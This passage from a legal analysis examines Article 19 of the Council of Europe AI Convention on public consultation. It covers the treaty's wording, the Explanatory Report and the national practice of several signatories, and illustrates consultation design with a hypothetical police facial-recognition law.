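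Paragraph 120 gives a non-exhaustive list of whom to involve: the general public, industry experts, academics, national human rights institutions and civil society. The neighbouring articles on discrimination and disability also apply whatever method a government chooses, so an online questionnaire that blind people could not use would be open to objection.

Paragraph 121 explains the discretion in "as appropriate" and suggests methods, from surveys and focus groups to citizen juries and public hearings. It ends by saying that governments "could" tell stakeholders how they assessed the outcomes and built them into policy, so the Convention does not entitle respondents to learn what became of their answers.

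The commentary also includes a softer version of the dropped sentence on outcomes. Under paragraph 119, the views of society "should be ascertained and taken into due consideration as far as possible". This is close to the bracketed text of December 2023, but with "should" instead of "shall" and an extra qualification. The paragraphs already had nearly their final wording when the Committee of Ministers sent a draft of the commentary to the Council's Parliamentary Assembly in late March 2024. The negotiators may therefore have accepted the softer version in return for dropping the binding one.

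Paragraph 119 of the commentary is weaker than the treaty. It concludes that meaningful public discussion and consultation "are recommended", but Article 19 says that each Party "shall" seek to ensure them. The commentary is not authoritative, so it cannot turn this obligation into a recommendation. The two texts are easier to reconcile if the recommendation applies to the word "meaningful", which is not in the treaty. On that reading, a Party must make some effort to consult, and the drafters advise it to make the consultation meaningful.

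### Whether a government could breach Article 19

A government accused of breaching Article 19 could say that the question was not important, that a public consultation would not have been appropriate, or that it had tried to hold one. It could cite the words "prompt", "recommended" and "insofar as appropriate" from the Explanatory Report. It could also rely on what it does already, since almost any democracy has held a parliamentary debate or a routine consultation on a bill that touched on AI. A critic could therefore fairly argue that the article is too loosely worded to breach.

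Article 19 imposes a duty to try, so a government that never tries has not met it. Article 1 requires measures that "give effect to the provisions" of the Convention and makes no exception for Article 19. The Explanatory Report also refers to the "legally binding obligations" in Chapters II to VI of the Convention, and Article 19 is in Chapter VI.

Article 15 uses the same verb as Article 19, "shall seek to ensure", in its rule on telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The Explanatory Report calls this rule an "obligation" and says that a chatbot on a government website would probably trigger it. It is hard to see why the same words should create an obligation in Article 15 and none in Article 19. States must also perform their treaties in good faith, so they cannot read "as appropriate" to mean "never".

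The reply is the stronger argument, but it protects the public only in extreme cases. A Party that spent years introducing AI into welfare, policing and schools without any public debate or consultation would probably be in breach. A Party that consulted regularly but avoided a single controversial question would have a reasonable defence. A Party that consulted widely and then ignored every answer would be even harder to challenge, because the negotiators left out the sentence containing the rule against doing so.

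## How Parties could carry out Article 19

To carry out Article 19, a Party has to design its own consultation process. It must decide what to ask, whom to involve, how to consult them, what to tell them, how to weigh their answers and how to respond.

In a hypothetical case, a Party's police want to use live facial recognition, which uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The interior ministry is considering a law that would ban this in public places unless a judge authorises a search for a missing child or a suspect in a serious crime. The Convention covers ordinary police work, so the national security exemption would not normally apply.

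### What to ask, and when

Governments often consult on a finished draft. The Council of Europe did so in July 2025, when it opened a six-week written consultation on draft guidance about generative AI and freedom of expression, as CADE's *The Council of Europe opens public consultation on AI* (2025) reported. Consulting at this stage is a good way to find mistakes, but the organisers have usually made the main choices by then.

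There is also a legal reason to consult early on a possible ban. Article 16(4) obliges a Party to assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or another measure only for uses of AI that it "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, each Party decides for itself what is incompatible. If a ministry never concludes that a use is incompatible, it never has to assess a ban, and so never reaches the stage at which the drafters thought public consultation important. It would do better to consult before deciding whether the use is incompatible.

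Before its remark about consulting on bans, the Explanatory Report says that a Party should consider a ban only if the risk is unacceptable, may examine whether other measures would reduce the risk, and should arrange reviews so that it can later change or lift the ban. Much of the ministry's consultation could cover these points, including what evidence should lead to a review.

Briefing papers from Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) for a workshop on the Convention, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), list the choices a legislature would face: which AI practices to ban, how to define them clearly, what exceptions to allow and whether to cover private as well as public bodies. The papers also note that a statutory ban on the state's own use of AI would be largely symbolic in Switzerland, because parliament could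 repeal it at any time. An alternative is to allow certain uses only where parliament has passed a law providing for them. A consultation that offered only a choice between a ban and no ban would miss that option.

In the hypothetical case, the ministry could therefore ask whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places at all and, if so, for what purposes and with whose permission.

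### Whom to involve, and how

Four of the methods that the Explanatory Report suggests differ mainly in who takes part and what a government can learn from them.

| Method | Who takes part | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open written consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond | Arguments, evidence and drafting errors that officials missed | How common a view is among the public |
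| Citizens' jury | A small group, picked by lot to reflect the population, which meets for several days | What a varied group recommends after questioning witnesses, and why | National opinion in percentages |
| Deliberative polling | A random sample, often of several hundred people, who answer the same survey before and after discussion | How opinions change when people learn more | Solutions that the survey questions leave out |
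| Expert panel | Specialists whom the government selects | The state of the evidence and where specialists disagree | Which trade-offs the public would accept |

Much of the difference between a jury and a deliberative poll is sample size. The margin of error on a percentage is about five points either way with a random sample of 400 people, and about 22 points with 20. A minister could learn almost nothing about national opinion from a jury's 12–8 vote, although the jurors' reasons might still be persuasive.

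An expert panel alone would not satisfy Article 19. An open written consultation comes closer, but participants send their answers to a ministry separately and do not discuss them with each other.

For facial recognition, the ministry could combine three methods. An expert panel would first report on how often the technology misidentifies people. A jury of 30 would then question the panel, the police, civil liberties groups and people whom officers had stopped by mistake. Finally, the ministry would publish a draft law, with the jury's recommendations, for 12 weeks of written comment. A jury of 30 might include only one or two people from the communities that the police stop most often, so the ministry should also hold separate meetings with those communities.

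### What participants need to know

People can't give a useful opinion on facial recognition if they know only that it is "99.9% accurate". Suppose cameras scan 50,000 faces in a day and wrongly flag one innocent person in every 1,000, or about 50 people. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system recognises eight of them, 50 of the day's 58 alerts, or 86%, are wrong. If the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000, about five of the day's 13 alerts are wrong.

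The jury would need these figures for the system the police intend to use, along with its cost, the number of arrests it has led to, and what officers do after an alert. Both the police and their critics should check the briefing before the jurors receive it. The ministry should also disclose anything it has already decided, so the jury does not spend a day discussing an option that is no longer available.

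### Weighing the answers and replying

Different methods can give conflicting results. The ministry might receive 9,000 written responses, 80% of them in favour of a full ban, while 22 of the 30 jurors accept the exceptions. It should not treat either figure as a referendum result, because the respondents chose themselves and the jury is small. It would do better to search the responses for arguments the jury never heard. If several lawyers wrote that judges approve nearly every such request, the ministry could recall the jury and ask whether a judge's permission was still a sufficient safeguard.

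The negotiators dropped the draft duty to take the outcomes of consultations into account, so a Party has to find a standard elsewhere, and English law has a good one. Since the 1980s, English courts have expected a public body that holds a consultation to do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow adequate time and conscientiously consider the responses. A court can overturn a decision if the consultation was unfair.

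Although the Convention does not require it, the ministry could promise at the outset to publish a reply to the jury's recommendations before parliament votes. For each main recommendation, the ministry would state whether it had accepted or rejected the advice, give its reasons and identify any clause that had changed.

### Asking the people a particular system affects

Suppose that parliament passes the law with its exceptions and a city's police force then chooses a system for the main railway station. Parliament has settled the society-wide question, and the relevant rule becomes Article 16(2)(c), on considering the views of people whose rights a system may affect. Those people would include commuters, station staff and people who live or sleep nearby.

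Neither exercise can replace the other. Residents near one station can't decide for the whole country whether the police should scan faces, and a national jury wouldn't know that one of that station's cameras also covers the entrance to a clinic.

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, includes a procedure for this second kind of consultation. The CAI adopted it in November 2024. Its four parts are an analysis of the system's context and risks, a stakeholder engagement process, an impact assessment and a plan for reducing harm. In the engagement process, the project team identifies the people a system could affect and decides how to involve them. The Bundesamt für Justiz notes that HUDERIA is not binding and that each country can adapt it.

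The police could try to do less. The Explanatory Report limits the duty to what is practicable and gives outside technical experts and civil society as examples of stakeholders, so a force might interview only a privacy charity. That would fit poorly with the treaty's emphasis on the people whose rights are at stake, especially at a station where those people would be easy to find.

### The precedent in biomedicine

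Governments have much longer experience with Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention, which is probably the model for Article 19 and has been in force since 1999. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee took two decades to produce its *Guide to Public Debate on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, published in 2020. The guide treats consultation as one part of public debate, alongside informing people and encouraging them to discuss an issue with each other. It is advisory and leaves governments free to choose their methods. The Parties to the AI Convention could ask for similar guidance much sooner.

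National law can be stricter than the treaty. Since 2011, French law has required a public debate, the *états généraux*, before any reform on ethical questions raised by advances in biology, medicine and health. The 2018 debate produced no consensus on opening fertility treatment to single women and female couples, but parliament legalised it in 2021. Parliament was free to decide after the debate, and Article 19 would leave a Party the same freedom.

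### Recent practice in Switzerland, Canada and the EU

The Swiss federal justice office's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (Bundesamt für Justiz, 2024) concluded that Switzerland, which signed the Convention in March 2025, already had suitable means of complying with Article 19. It relied mainly on the *Vernehmlassung*, the formal consultation on federal bills, in which any person or organisation may comment. It also cited the Plateforme Tripartite, a digital policy network open to interested people from business, civil society, academia and government.

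This conclusion is reasonable for federal legislation but covers little else. A *Vernehmlassung* normally begins with a draft, but important questions about AI can arise when nobody is planning a bill. The analysis also leaves out cantonal law, although the cantons run most Swiss policing. It therefore does not show that a canton would have to consult anyone before its police adopted facial recognition.

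Switzerland consulted before drafting its implementing law. On 27 October 2025, the Federal Office of Justice (Office fédéral de la justice) held a one-day workshop on nine topics, including red lines, oversight and transparency. It had issued the briefing papers 12 days earlier. The participant list, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), has about 65 names, including people from Google, UBS, AlgorithmWatch, a trade union and the national human rights institution, and six members of parliament from six parties. Everyone is listed under an organisation or a public office, so this was multistakeholder consultation without a wider public discussion. The office published a 76-page synthesis, *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’IA* (2025), a month later.

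It is too early to measure the workshop's effect. The justice office is preparing a draft bill, due by the end of 2026, according to the Federal Chancellery. The formal consultation will follow in spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the federal communications office (OFCOM). The page lists transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment as subjects of the bill. The workshop discussed most of these, but this is weak evidence that it influenced the bill, because the justice office had already found gaps in transparency, impact assessment and supervision in 2024. OFCOM's list does not mention bans or Article 19, and Article 19 was not one of the workshop's nine topics either.

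Canada, another signatory, reached far more people. In October 2025, its government ran a month-long online consultation on a new national AI strategy, alongside an expert task force. More than 11,000 people took part. The government used AI models to help sort the answers and published a summary early in 2026. Civil society groups objected to the short deadline and to how strongly industry was represented on the task force, and started their own consultation. The government presented its consultation as preparation for the strategy, not as a step under the Convention.

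The European Commission's consultation on the AI Act's definition of AI and its banned practices was the closest of the three to the facial recognition case, because those practices include some police uses of the technology. It ran for four weeks in late 2024 and drew nearly 400 replies. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which analysed them for the Commission, found that almost half came from industry and only about 6% from citizens. The Commission issued its guidelines in February 2025 but did not publish the analysis of the replies until May. It held the consultation to help apply the AI Act, not under Article 19, and the EU had by then signed the Convention but not ratified it.

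### What the declarations on private companies change

A Party's declaration under Article 3 may affect whether Article 19 covers a supermarket that scans customers' faces for known shoplifters. By October 2026, three signatories had made declarations to the Council of Europe about private actors.

- Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Once it is a Party, Article 19 will clearly cover important questions about the supermarket's cameras.
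- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Whether it would have to consult the public about shops is therefore unsettled.
- The EU will apply the same chapters as Norway, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act, with other EU law contributing where relevant.

The EU's declaration is hard to assess. The AI Act has an advisory forum for industry, civil society and academics, but no general duty to consult the public on important questions about AI. In the Commission's case for joining the Convention, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), the summary of the treaty's rules covers remedies, risk assessment, bans and oversight but not public consultation. A better basis is the Treaty on European Union, which already requires the Commission to "carry out broad consultations with parties concerned". That duty covers the Commission's own proposals,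 so it would not oblige a member state to hold a debate about, for example, facial recognition in its shops.

### Who would check

Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within its first two years as a Party, and periodically after that. If the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the first reports would be due by 1 April 2029. Under Article 24, each Party must describe what it has done to apply the Convention to public authorities and to address risks from private actors. The article doesn't mention public consultation, so a government could report fully on its AI laws without saying whom it consulted. However, the Conference decides the format of the reports, and could require each Party to list its consultations, how many people took part and what changed as a result.

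The Conference consists of the Parties' representatives. It can recommend how to interpret the Convention, for example by saying which questions count as "important". According to the Explanatory Report, such recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. The EU intends to seek 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state. If it succeeded and every other Party had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes when the Convention entered into force with five Parties.

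Article 23(2)(f) provides for cooperation with stakeholders, "including through public hearings where appropriate", but it does not give anyone the right to demand a hearing or to submit a competing account of a government's record. The Conference of the Parties could grant both rights in its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within 12 months of the Convention's entry into force. Governments that excluded observers from the drafting group would then have to decide how much observers may participate in the follow-up.

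Each Party's domestic oversight mechanism under Article 26 also covers Article 19. It must act independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A national human rights institution would be well placed to ask why a ministry had adopted facial recognition without a public debate. The Explanatory Report also accepts oversight functions within government bodies, as long as they are sufficiently independent. The independence requirement could be a difficulty for the EU, because the Commission runs most of the consultations and also expects to monitor the Convention's implementation.

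A citizen who wanted to challenge a poor consultation would have to rely on national law, and the prospects would vary widely from one Party to another. Chapter VII, which covers follow-up, does not create a court or other body to hear individual complaints, and the complaints procedure in Article 14 would not help people whom a ministry failed to consult. Article 29 requires Parties to settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means, but a government is unlikely to start a dispute because another country consulted its own citizens badly.
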